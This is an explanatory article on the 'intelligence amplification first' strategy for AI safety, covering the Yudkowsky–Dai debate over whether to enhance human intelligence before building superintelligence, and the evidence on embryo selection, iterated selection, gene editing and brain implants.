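# Intelligence Amplification First: Enhancing Humans Before Building Superintelligent AI

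## What is the case for making humans smarter before building superintelligent AI?

Intelligence amplification (IA) means improving people's ability to solve problems, whether through biology, implants or tools. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence favor "IA first", the strategy of amplifying human intelligence before anyone builds a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They expect that people today would fail to make such a mind safe and that smarter people would do better. Under the opposing strategy, "AI first", today's researchers would build a safe superintelligent AI and leave human enhancement for later, perhaps with the AI's help.

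Early writers called a superintelligent AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity a Friendly AI, and any other superintelligent AI unfriendly. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Both sides want a Friendly AI and think an unfriendly one could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether human enhancement should come first. IA first also combines two proposals that could be pursued separately, speeding up enhancement and slowing down AI until the enhanced people are ready to work. Most of the debate has taken place in forum posts and comment threads, among a fairly small group of people with very little data, so it relies far more on plausibility arguments than on findings.

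The idea of amplifying intelligence is older than this worry. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed a research programme to help people understand and solve complex problems. He treated a trained person and their artifacts (above all computers), language and methods as one system. He wanted researchers to pursue the quickest gains first, then use the added ability to make further gains. Later IA writers kept this compounding loop but dropped his view that a person's effectiveness is unlikely to be "intelligence limited" while better tools and methods could still add so much.

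Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the enhancement of human intelligence Intelligence Amplification (IA) and described it as a second route to superhuman minds. He thought it very likely a "much easier road" than pure AI, since in humans nature has already solved the hardest development problems. Most of his examples were networks and interfaces, such as chess teams of people and computers. He had hoped to conclude that IA was clearly safer, but he could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make a sinister elite, and Vinge added that a mind built from nothing might be more benign than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. He also doubted that anyone could hold AI back, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

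### The case for AI first

By the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), had chosen to pursue AI rather than intelligence amplification (IA). A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) traces Yudkowsky's plan to build a Friendly AI to two documents from 2001, one of them a message on the SL4 mailing list. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, dates his own opposition to 2004 and quotes a message from that year in which he urged the institute to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and to plan for IA "once the requisite technologies become available".

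Yudkowsky (2008) gave his reasons in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He agreed with the other side that the present state of the world cannot last, comparing civilisation to a pen balanced on its tip. He suspected that the practical alternatives were "becoming smarter or becoming extinct". He disagreed with them about which technology would arrive first.

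Yudkowsky worked through a deliberately extreme case, in which engineers scan a human brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then upgrade the resulting mind. Running the scan would take far more computing power than the brain itself has. Making the scan would probably require molecular nanotechnology, which could also put more processing power on a desk than all living brains have together. Neuroscientists would already have spent some years learning from extremely detailed pictures of neural circuits. Upgrading the mind without driving it mad would require understanding how the brain's high-level functions produce intelligence. Anyone with all of this, Yudkowsky reasoned, could already have built an AI. He compared enhancing humans to scaling a bird up to the size of a 747, and building AI to building the 747 from scratch, which is hard but still easier.

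He also saw little value in milder enhancement. Caffeine will not make anyone much smarter than Einstein, and unless a technique produces minds smarter than any existing human, the same effort might do more good by finding an extremely smart living person and setting them to work. Techniques strong enough to produce such minds are dangerous because a brain pushed far from its natural design may go insane, and an insane genius might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He also expected biological enhancement to be slow, because regulators might refuse human experiments and even geniuses take years to learn a field.

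The chapter's most important strategic argument is about whether to delay work on Friendly AI until humans have been enhanced. If AI is far harder than enhancement, augmented people will arrive anyway, and working on Friendly AI in the meantime will have done no harm. If AI is easier, the years spent waiting could be fatal. Deliberately delaying that work could therefore help only in what Yudkowsky called "a relatively small region of possibility". He was not very confident in this. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a Friendly AI first, and that he might change jobs if someone found an enhancement technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

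The engineering half of this objection is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the case of brain scanning. People can choose among embryos using genetic predictions, or clone a genius, without understanding how a brain produces intelligence. Only the objection about time still applies to methods like these, and it is serious.

### Two thresholds

In a July 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, Dai argued that IA should come first. He too began from the instability of a world with nothing smarter than an ordinary human, which seems unlikely to persist for billions of years. Eventually somebody creates a Friendly superintelligence (from scratch or by improving human minds), an unfriendly one appears, or civilisation collapses. Which of the two routes to a Friendly superintelligence to push for depends on how hard Friendly AI is to build and how likely people are to build an unfriendly one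 by accident while trying. If building Friendly AI took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, he noted, there would be little point in starting on it now.

Dai's central step compares the minimum ability needed for a non-negligible chance of building a Friendly AI with the minimum needed to build an unfriendly one, for which humans seem "at best just barely smart enough". He thought it would be surprising if the two minimums were the same. A Friendly AI can hardly be easier to build, because it has to meet every requirement for a working superintelligence and one more. Dai acknowledged that he was relying on intuition about how far apart the minimums are and whether human ability falls between them.

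The two minimums imply the inverted U that Dai assumed, in which the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases. The least intelligent builders can't build a superintelligence at all. Somewhat smarter ones build one but get its goals wrong. Very smart ones get the goals right, or see that they can't and stop.

To use invented numbers, suppose builders start to get superintelligent AI working at an IQ of around 155 and start to get it right at around 180.

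| IQ of the builders | Chance they get a superintelligence working | Chance it is Friendly, if it works | Disaster | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 155 | 40% | 5% | 38% | 2% |
| 170 | 80% | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| 185 | 95% | 80% | 19% | 76% |
| 200 | 99% | 97% | 3% | 96% |

If today's best team is at 155, raising it to 185 halves the chance of disaster and turns a hopeless project into a promising one, which illustrates Dai's case. Raising it only to 170 increases the chance of disaster from 38% to 60%. On these numbers, a modest enhancement moves the team up the inverted U, toward greater risk, and the argument doesn't rule this out. Getting safely past the peak would take either a large jump or a good deal of restraint from people at intermediate levels.

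The other gap is time, because a higher threshold can exist without anyone being able to reach it before somebody else acts at the lower one. Suppose the researchers at 185 need 25 years to be born, grow up and train, and each year there is a 4% chance that some unenhanced group builds an unfriendly AI. The world then has a 36% chance of lasting until they start, and the overall chance of success is about 27%, still far better than the 2% from one attempt today. If the yearly risk is 15%, the chance of lasting that long falls below 2%, and IA first succeeds about 1.3% of the time, which is worse than trying now. If the yearly risk is 1%, it succeeds about 59% of the time.

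Dai's recommendations fit this reading. He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which he put at an IQ of 180 or more, while trying to delay all significant AI efforts until those children had grown into researchers. He also mentioned drugs or neurosurgery for living adults, and brain emulation followed by enhancement in software. He thought failure under this approach would be less severe, because a disaster caused by amplified humans would probably still leave a future at least partly shaped by human values. Vinge's worry about minds bred for deadly competition bears directly on that claim, and Dai did not answer it in the post.

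He did answer Yudkowsky's argument about waiting, in a comment. He argued that if an unfriendly AI is about as hard to achieve as human enhancement, and a Friendly one is much harder, then work on Friendly AI does harm, because it takes people and money away from enhancement and helps unfriendly AI arrive first. I think this rebuts the claim of "no harm done".

 It shows that the harmless region is smaller than Yudkowsky allowed, though not how large the harmful one is.

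### Replies from 2011 to 2013

Dai reported in the 2011 comments that Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a document arguing for IA first, and that most of its roughly two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. He was surprised that so few people spoke up for AI first. Carl Shulman offered one defence of the small Friendly AI team, in a prediction that a reader of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* later found. Shulman expected such a team to adopt very high standards of proof and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. If so, the team could leave the dangerous middle of the curve by stopping, without anyone getting smarter.

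In a related exchange, Dai explained that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because his results seemed to help the builders of unfriendly AI as much as anyone. His opponent asked what brain emulation would change. He said emulated researchers could do thousands of subjective years of work in a short time, but so could their reckless competitors, and the same race would resume at higher speed. Dai answered that the new race would be fairer. Friendly AI researchers need a huge lead today because their task is much harder, but in a race for emulation they might need only a small one, and a winner would have no pressing reason to build an AI at once. The opponent thought that beating every other AI effort was unlikely, and that Friendly AI was worth trying early in case it proved easy, since nobody knew how hard it was.

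In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, doubted the higher threshold. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the development of unfriendly AI, which is easier. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either keeps rising with IQ beyond about 140. As evidence that they might, he cited a rise in atheism at very high IQs, but a commenter pointed out that the article he had linked compared more and less prestigious scientists and did not measure IQ.

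In Dai's version, the threshold depends only on intelligence, so a given level is either enough or not. But if ordinary smart people could do the job in a century, as Muehlhauser estimates, more time can make up for less intelligence. Delaying AI long enough might then achieve by itself what Dai wanted from delay and enhancement together.

He gave the most weight to how an enhancement technique would spread. Everyone would want a powerful one, so it would speed up science and the economy in general, including AI, and he wrote that he leaned, sadly, towards thinking a slower world had better odds. He thought it would be very hard to restrict the technique to Friendly AI researchers, unless it carried something like a 10% chance of cancer, in which case only the most devoted might take it. On the question of ability, one commenter thought he should have asked how often a team that believes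 it has built a Friendly AI is right. A smarter team should be fooled less often, which matters a great deal if there is only one try.

### Dai's later case

Dai has since shifted his emphasis towards philosophy. He thinks humans are terrible at making philosophical progress compared with technological progress, and suspects that AIs may have the same imbalance or a worse one. This matters because anyone who builds a superintelligence has to answer questions about what is good and how an agent ought to reason, or find a safe way to delegate them. Dai would happily delegate them, but he would struggle to know whether the answers were correct. That first requires progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it works.

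In 2025 he said his best bet was an AI pause combined with genetic enhancement of human intelligence. The enhanced humans would solve metaphilosophy and the other parts of AI safety, then either pass the remaining philosophy to a superintelligence or decide for themselves what to do next. The plan keeps both halves of his 2011 proposal, but the higher threshold is now philosophical competence. It therefore depends more than before on Muehlhauser's open question of whether that competence grows with IQ.

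*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* supports the same case by criticizing an alternative. Dai argues that MIRI's plan of around 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI, was bad even given what people knew at the time. The builders would have put their own controversial metaethics (their theory of what moral claims are) into the machine. They would have held enormous power along the way, without the consent of most of the world. Their example also predictably drew others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race.

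His most general objection is that a small team working fast and in secret could not be justifiably confident that it had missed no flaws. Cryptographers, working on an easier problem, have published security proofs, had the whole research community examine them, and found years later that an assumption was false. A careful team would never launch the AI, which made the plan pointless, and launching it anyway would be reckless. The same objection would apply to a small, secretive team of enhanced geniuses, so it supports the pause more directly than it supports the enhancement.

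Commenters disputed some of the history. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Dai's wording in an early version, which said MIRI planned to "take over the world", and Dai changed it. Habryka also granted that human intelligence augmentation now looks like a much better bet than it did to those who argued against it. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI directly partly explains why the IA-first case faded after 2011, but says he has no direct evidence. Another commenter called Yudkowsky's rejection of enhancement "fairly tepid" and offered a more mundane explanation, that people assumed MIRI was already working on it.

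The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued the other side in a comment he rated as three-quarters his honest opinion. He thought any other project to build superintelligence would share most of the faults on Dai's list, so showing that MIRI's plan was bad was of little use without comparing it to an alternative. He also argued against enhancement. Most existing geniuses do not work on Friendly AI, and he thought geniuses had done more to advance unfriendly AI. He expected more of them to speed up every kind of research, bringing the world to the same outcome sooner. He saw little sign that high intelligence makes people aware of AI risk or leads them to good decisions about it, and he thought a few thousand new geniuses would not replace the executives and politicians now in charge.

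If Dai is right about the thresholds, Byrnes's model omits a possible benefit of speeding up all research equally. The speedup could make it possible to build a Friendly AI where no number of present-day people could, and that could be worth having even if the dangerous work speeds up as well. The benefit is lost if the dangerous work finishes first, which the speedup makes more likely under Byrnes's model. Byrnes had some sympathy for selecting on personality along with intelligence, to get researchers inclined to seek the truth, though the science for it does not yet exist. In December 2025 he added that even if it did, he saw no reason to expect parents to choose such children more often than children who would make the problem worse.

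## How much could choosing or editing embryos raise intelligence?

Advocates of IA first now put most of their hopes in genetics, mainly because it doesn't require a theory of how the brain works. Geneticists can compare the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people to see which variants are more common among high scorers. Adding up the small effects of these variants gives a polygenic score, a prediction of the trait from DNA alone. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes this approach as copying nature's work.

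One worry is that any brain change that made people smarter without a drawback should have evolved already, so the remaining changes probably have drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and lists several ways around it. Selection in a laboratory can be much stronger than selection in the wild, and some old drawbacks hardly matter any more, such as the extra food needed by a brain that uses more energy. This is a good answer for known drawbacks, but it doesn't help with any that nobody has noticed.

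### One embryo out of ten

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom did the basic sum in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos from the same couple. They are siblings, so their genes differ, and so do their predicted IQs. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, then implanting the embryo with the highest one brings an average gain, over an embryo picked at random, of

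expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution) × (SD of predicted IQ among the sibling embryos)

Shulman and Bostrom set the SD at 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is expected to be about 1.54 SDs above the average, or about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one. The right-hand column gives the paper's figures for a single round of selection.

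| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum, in SDs | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of ten embryos adds 11.5 IQ points, the next ninety embryos add about 7 more, and the nine hundred after that add between 5 and 6. Returns fall because each new embryo helps only if it beats all the others, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance of doing so. When the number of embryos is large, the gain grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but "likely not drastic" effects over the next 50 years, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

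### The same sum with real scores

The 7.5 in the formula requires a score that predicts 50% of the variation in IQ, far more than any existing score does. About half of the genetic variation in a population is between siblings, so if a score predicts a share *a* of the variation in IQ, the SD of its predictions among sibling embryos is 15 × √(*a*/2), which equals 7.5 points when *a* is 50%.

Scores also lose accuracy inside families. A score built from the general population partly picks up the effects of upbringing, because parents who pass on certain variants also tend to provide certain kinds of home. That helps when comparing strangers, but all of one couple's embryos would grow up in the same home. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev takes this up in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, using a large study of siblings from 2022. He puts the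 most that a score based on common variants could ever predict within families at 14% of the variation in IQ, and the best score he had at 4.9%. Putting both figures into the formula, next to some older assumptions, gives this:

| Assumption about the score | Share of IQ variation predicted | SD among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
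| Ceiling in a 2016–17 analysis by Gwern Branwen | 33% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Gusev's figure for an existing score | 4.9% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

So the 11.5 points shrink to fewer than four. Gusev simulated 100,000 families and also got a maximum gain of 6 points. He notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average. The comparison is a fair warning to parents, who would never notice a gain of this size in one child, but it is less fair as an argument about whole populations, where a small shift in the average changes how many people end up at the top.

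Older estimates are similar. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes how Shai Carmi and colleagues simulated embryos for real and invented couples in 2019. They found that the embryo with the highest genetic score for height out of ten would be only three centimetres taller than the average. In Neuroscience News' *Simulations suggest embryo selection based on traits like height or IQ*, Carmi put the gain from choosing among five embryos at 2.5 IQ points and stressed that no individual child was guaranteed even that.

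These gains assume that nothing goes wrong during IVF. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen, an independent researcher, estimated that choosing from ten embryos using the best genetic score available in 2016 could add about 3 IQ points. He then modelled the whole IVF process using data from two groups of patients, accounting for abnormal eggs, embryos that don't survive freezing, failed implantations and miscarriages. The expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. The highest-scoring embryo often never becomes a baby, and neither does the second-highest. *PEStimate*, a more recent online tool for predicting the results of screening embryos for disease, is the first to account for embryos that fail to implant, and it shows that earlier estimates of reduced risk were too high.

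The 14% ceiling is open to dispute. Benson-Tilsen attributes more than 70% of the differences in IQ between people to genes, which would leave much room for better scores. Gusev's figure covers only the additive effects of common variants, so including rarer variants might raise it. But even a score as good as the one Shulman and Bostrom imagined would add less than one SD when choosing from ten embryos. Nearly everyone in this debate, including the enthusiasts, agrees that a single round of selection is too weak for an IA-first plan that needs researchers far beyond today's best. An IVF cycle typically yields about five embryos, according to *superbabies putting the pieces together*, and probably none of them will be one in a million.

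### Breeding in the laboratory

A more powerful idea is to select again and again without waiting for anyone to grow up. MIRI first described this method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009, and Shulman and Bostrom developed it in their paper. It has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and pick those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which should mature within six months or less.
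3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough, then implant an embryo from the last round.

At six months each, ten generations of embryo selection would take five years, while ten human generations would take two centuries or more. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that selecting one in ten embryos would raise IQ by less than 65 points over five generations and less than 130 over ten. These limits are slightly above the totals from multiplying the gain from one generation by the number of generations (58 and 115). The real gains would be smaller because each round of selection reduces the genetic variation available to the next.

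With the weaker score in the last row of the table above, ten rounds at 3.6 points each would add 36 points before allowing for diminishing returns. That would still turn an average embryo into a very bright one. Repeated selection can therefore make up for a weak score, as long as higher scores do mean higher intelligence. But Gusev reports that in a 2022 analysis of British data, the variants' direct effects on a person's own IQ were negatively correlated (about −0.59) with the effects that seemed to come through the parents. He suspects confounding that nobody understands yet. A small error of that sort hardly matters when a couple picks one embryo out of five, but ten rounds of selection on the same score would multiply it.

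Crossing a few embryos with each other for many rounds would also cause inbreeding, so the laboratory would have to use a large pool of donors or devote part of its selection to removing harmful recessive genes. Either way, the children would be less closely related to the people raising them, which Shulman and Bostrom thought could deter parents.

The main obstacle is step two, because no one has yet made human sperm and eggs from stem cells that lead to a healthy birth. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that put the first such birth in the mid-2030s. Even then, one birth would show only that a single pass works. When Branwen wrote, he thought the full procedure was more than ten years off and guessed that the first optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. MIRI nevertheless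 singled out the procedure in 2013 as perhaps the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from brain emulation, strong enough to change the odds of getting a Friendly AI, though it could not tell whether the procedure would raise or lower them.

### Editing

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly instead of relying on chance to produce the desired genes. *How to Make Superbabies*, published in February 2025 by two pseudonymous LessWrong writers, GeneSmith and kman, argued that with a safe and reliable way to modify genes in embryos, people could have children who live several decades longer than their peers, have the "raw intellectual horsepower" for research worthy of a Nobel prize, and rarely suffer from depression. GeneSmith runs a start-up working on multiplex editing (making many edits at once), and so has a stake in this.

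Suppose, for illustration, that each favourable edit adds 0.3 IQ points. A hundred edits would add 30 points, and a second hundred would add another 30, whereas choosing from two hundred embryos instead of one hundred would add almost nothing.

Making hundreds of edits directly in an embryo is far beyond current tools, and every cut risks damage elsewhere in the genome. The more promising route starts with stem cells, which technicians can edit, grow in bulk and check before using. They then have to turn an edited cell into a child, most likely by first making an egg or sperm from it. Several companies, including Conception and Ovelle, are trying to make eggs, and they will need to test the method in monkeys before trying it in humans. Sperm may be easier, because a doctor could put edited sperm-producing stem cells back into the testicles, where they would produce sperm naturally. Making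 eggs or sperm from stem cells is the largest bottleneck for editing, and iterated selection faces it too. One commenter on *how to make superbabies* noted that MIRI had about $19.8 million in assets at the end of 2023, and thought it could comfortably pay for the primate experiments of Velychko, a stem-cell researcher.

Knowing what to edit is also difficult. A polygenic score relies on markers, which often do nothing themselves but sit close to a variant that does. Selection still works because the embryo inherits both, but editing only such a marker has no effect. If 40% of the two hundred edits in the example hit the causal variant, the gain drops from 60 points to 24. In his comparison of methods, Branwen lists this among the main drawbacks of editing, along with the unknown number of edits a cell can safely take.

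The gains also depend on whether the effects of different variants add up. A commenter asked what would happen if one variant raised IQ by 2 points and another by 1, but the two together produced someone who could multiply twelve-digit numbers and couldn't tie their shoes. Participants in *SRG 4*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had argued over the same point a decade earlier. One complained that biologists ignore how much a gene's effect depends on other genes. Others answered that adding up individual effects already accounts for most of the heritable variation in traits like height. The first participant partly accepted the explanation that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation and so favours variants that work well whatever other genes they are combined with.

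That reply is convincing for people within the normal range, because the data come from them. It is much weaker for a child with more favourable variants than any human has ever had. Some variants may simply remove faults, and adding more of these should keep helping. Others may shift the balance between brain functions, and adding too many of these could shift it too far. No one knows how many variants are of each kind, and we can't find out from data on living people.

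### Seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people about seven SDs above the mean, an IQ of about 205. Only about one person in a trillion would naturally score that high, and roughly a hundred billion humans have ever been born, so there has probably never been one. He wants such people because he thinks surviving the creation of AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He doesn't aim higher because pushing further from ordinary human development adds risk. This argument supports wanting people smarter than anyone alive, but it doesn't show why the target should be seven SDs rather than, say, five. Dai had asked only for people at von Neumann's level.

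His calculation for reaching it starts from a published score that predicts more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which means the score and IQ have a correlation of at least a third. If a laboratory can raise the score by ten SDs, IQ should rise by a third of that, about 3.3 SDs or 50 points. He thinks one technique could raise the score that much in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if someone gets it to work in cultured cells. The technique repeats the gene-shuffling cell division that makes sperm and eggs, and selects among the results.

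With Gusev's 4.9% instead of 12%, the same calculation gives about 33 points. Even a gain of 50 points would take the average child only to 150, so reaching 205 would also require able parents or luck. If children with an average of 150 still varied with an SD of 15, about one in 8,000 would reach 205, and a programme would need about 8 million births to produce a thousand of them. Starting with unusually able parents would greatly reduce the number of births needed.

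He ranks changes to the embryo's genome first, well above brain implants and gene editing in adults, and writes: "This is the way that will work." He dismisses most other proposals, from brain training to better sleep, as too weak to produce geniuses. He warns that he made up the numbers in the table summarising his ranking, so it is best read as one well-informed person's ordering. He thinks the genetics is already good enough and that the field is held back by epigenetics, the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. To develop normally, an embryo needs the particular pattern of marks that sperm and eggs carry, and biologists can't yet reliably recreate that pattern in a cell that has spent months in a dish.

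### Products and funding in late 2026

Parents today can buy only the weakest method, a single round of selection. Orchid, one of the better-known companies, screens embryos for the risk of conditions such as schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and cancer. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review, lists educational attainment, height and skin tone among the traits offered elsewhere. Educational attainment is a rough proxy for intelligence and a poor one to select on. Gusev estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about ten months of schooling, even with the best possible polygenic score.

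Parents may not be trying to maximise IQ. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the psychologist Russell Warne and Jonathan Anomaly discuss why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and how they weigh intelligence against health. Giving any weight to health lowers the IQ gain below the formula's estimate.

Opinion outside the companies is mostly skeptical. Clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by a breast cancer score with choosing them by the usual visual grading, and found that the chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. It advises against using such scores alone to choose embryos. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely went further in Fortune's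 *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025), saying that scientists "know almost nothing about" intelligence and the other talents that Silicon Valley parents care about most. This is close to true of the mechanisms but goes too far about prediction, since a score that explains 5% of the variation within families still has some predictive value, though it is weak.

Few people are working towards the stronger methods. Benson-Tilsen helps run the Berkeley Genomics Project, a small organisation that promotes reprogenetics, the use of genetic selection or editing in reproduction. Its Reproductive Frontiers Summit took place in Berkeley in June 2025 and June 2026. GeneSmith followed the 2025 post with a practical guide for parents in April 2026.

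In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round dedicated to "human self-enhancement and empowerment" and planned to give out $2 million to $4 million. The fund presents enhancement, especially of intelligence, as a way for humans to keep pace with AI. Benson-Tilsen, one of the advisers recommending grants, has said he is mainly looking for projects that could lead to geniuses rather than small improvements. The sum is about a tenth of what the fund expected to distribute that year and would cover only the early stages of most of the work described here. Applications closed in July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November, but as of early December it did not appear to have published a list of recipients.

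## Could adults be enhanced sooner, by gene editing, implants or AI tools?

A child born next year from an edited embryo would be ready to do research in the late 2040s. Anyone who expects superintelligent AI before then has a reason to enhance adults who have already spent years learning a field. The main proposals are to edit genes in adult brain cells, connect brains to computers, and turn AI systems into better tools for thought.

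### Editing the adult brain

In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), GeneSmith and kman proposed editing the genes of living adults. They later turned to embryos. GeneSmith had shelved the idea of editing adults more than a year earlier, but returned to it because AI was moving so fast that embryo selection might come too late to help. The plan was to make alignment researchers smarter and then ask them to solve alignment.

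GeneSmith's post uses the same additive model as a polygenic score. It estimates that 10,000 to 24,000 variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points. Under this model, a genome could have a predicted IQ of about 900, but GeneSmith expects the model to hold only somewhat beyond the present human range.

Researchers would first have to find the causal variants, as they would for embryos. They would then need editors for hundreds or thousands of sites. GeneSmith and kman favoured base editors and prime editors, which are newer relatives of the CRISPR gene-cutting tool. These don't cut both strands of the DNA at once, which can scramble the site or kill the cell. To get the editors into the brain, a doctor would inject lipid nanoparticles into a vein. These are the tiny fat particles that carried mRNA in some COVID vaccines. Brain cells would use the mRNA they carry to build the editor.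 The patient might need many rounds of treatment.

The estimated gain starts from what the same edits would do in an embryo and then multiplies by a series of guesses:

share of the gain left in an adult = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

The first 0.5 is the share of intended edits that succeed in an average brain cell. The other 0.5 accounts for variants that act while the brain is developing. The remaining numbers allow for variants that gene editors can't reach, variants in protein-coding DNA that are too risky to edit, and harm from stray edits. With the data available in 2023, from about 135,000 people, the best edits would add around 30 IQ points in an embryo and so about 6 in an adult. The post's larger figure of more than 100 points assumes data from three million people and 2,500 edits.

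The guess about development matters a great deal but has little evidence behind it. Genetic studies compare people whose genes differed from conception, so they can't show what a variant would do if introduced at age 35. One gene the post discusses, DCX, is about 80 times less active at 27 than at its peak before birth, and editing its controls in an adult would probably do nothing. More encouragingly, groups of genes involved in synapses and in the insulation of nerve fibres stay active throughout adulthood. A later reviewer of the post did not believe adults would gain much, arguing that development accounts for nearly everything and leaves "maybe 1%–20%". In the table, that range is interpreted as the share of a variant's effect that an adult would still get, and the other guesses are unchanged.

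| Share of the effect left in adulthood | IQ gain, 2023 data | IQ gain, three million people and 2,500 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (GeneSmith and kman) | 6 | 100 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 2 |

Forty points would still be plenty for IA first, so doubt about development doesn't rule out the proposal by itself. But nobody can make 2,500 different edits in one cell. The most GeneSmith had found was 31 with base editors and 3 with prime editors, in a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. In 2025, *How to Make Superbabies* put the record for stem cells at about ten cumulative edits.

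Delivery may be harder still. The brain has roughly 200 billion cells, and the editors must reach most of them. The liver traps most nanoparticles, and the rest must cross the blood-brain barrier. GeneSmith pointed to a study in which researchers got particles across by attaching a molecule that fits a receptor used by cholesterol. Those particles carried chemotherapy drugs to glial cells, the brain's support cells, and neurons might need a different molecule. Repeated doses could also provoke the immune system. And technicians can't discard a badly edited cell in the brain as they can in a dish.

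Different neurons would end up with different sets of edits. In the post, GeneSmith is somewhat reassured that people function even though an average neuron carries about 1,500 random mutations by age 45. The comparison is reasonable but limited because, as GeneSmith admits, deliberate edits would cluster near the parts of the genome that matter.

The plan called for about $795,000 for a first year of work on cultured cells, then tests in mice, cows and chimpanzees. Cows were included because breeders have good polygenic scores for traits such as milk yield, so a trial could test whether editing an adult animal changes a trait at all. GeneSmith gave the project a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years.

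A story in Jewish World Review identifies GeneSmith and kman as Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, the founders of the California start-up Bootstrap Bio. *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reported that by 2025 they had moved from adults to reproductive cells. The company said it ceased operations in late 2025, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The closure tells us little about the biology, because the cow experiment that might have settled the question about adults never took place.

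### Implants

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to pursue a different approach, the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records from or stimulates the brain and connects it to a computer. He argued that people already extend their minds with phones and computers, but get information out of their heads very slowly because they type with their thumbs. A BCI could transfer that information faster, and with enough bandwidth, humans might keep pace with AI or merge with it.

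Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant in January 2024. It had 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Many of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, and the company changed its software to make better use of those that remained. Arbaugh later controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, compared with roughly 10 for Neuralink staff using a mouse. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials, and participants were using their implants to control computers, play games and move robotic arms.

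A brain implant for controlling a computer is a large gain for someone who can't move their hands, but for a healthy researcher it would work only about as well as a computer mouse and would require brain surgery.

Nick Bostrom had predicted much of this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding. He also doubted that bandwidth was the real limit, because the eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second and the slow part is making sense of them. He argued that one brain could not simply download what another knows, because each brain stores concepts in its own pattern of connections.

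Bostrom's point about input seems right, and it applies to faster screens as well as to implants. A person can't understand a proof faster just because it arrives faster. Musk was mainly talking about output, where the channel is narrow, but slow typing isn't what limits most hard research.

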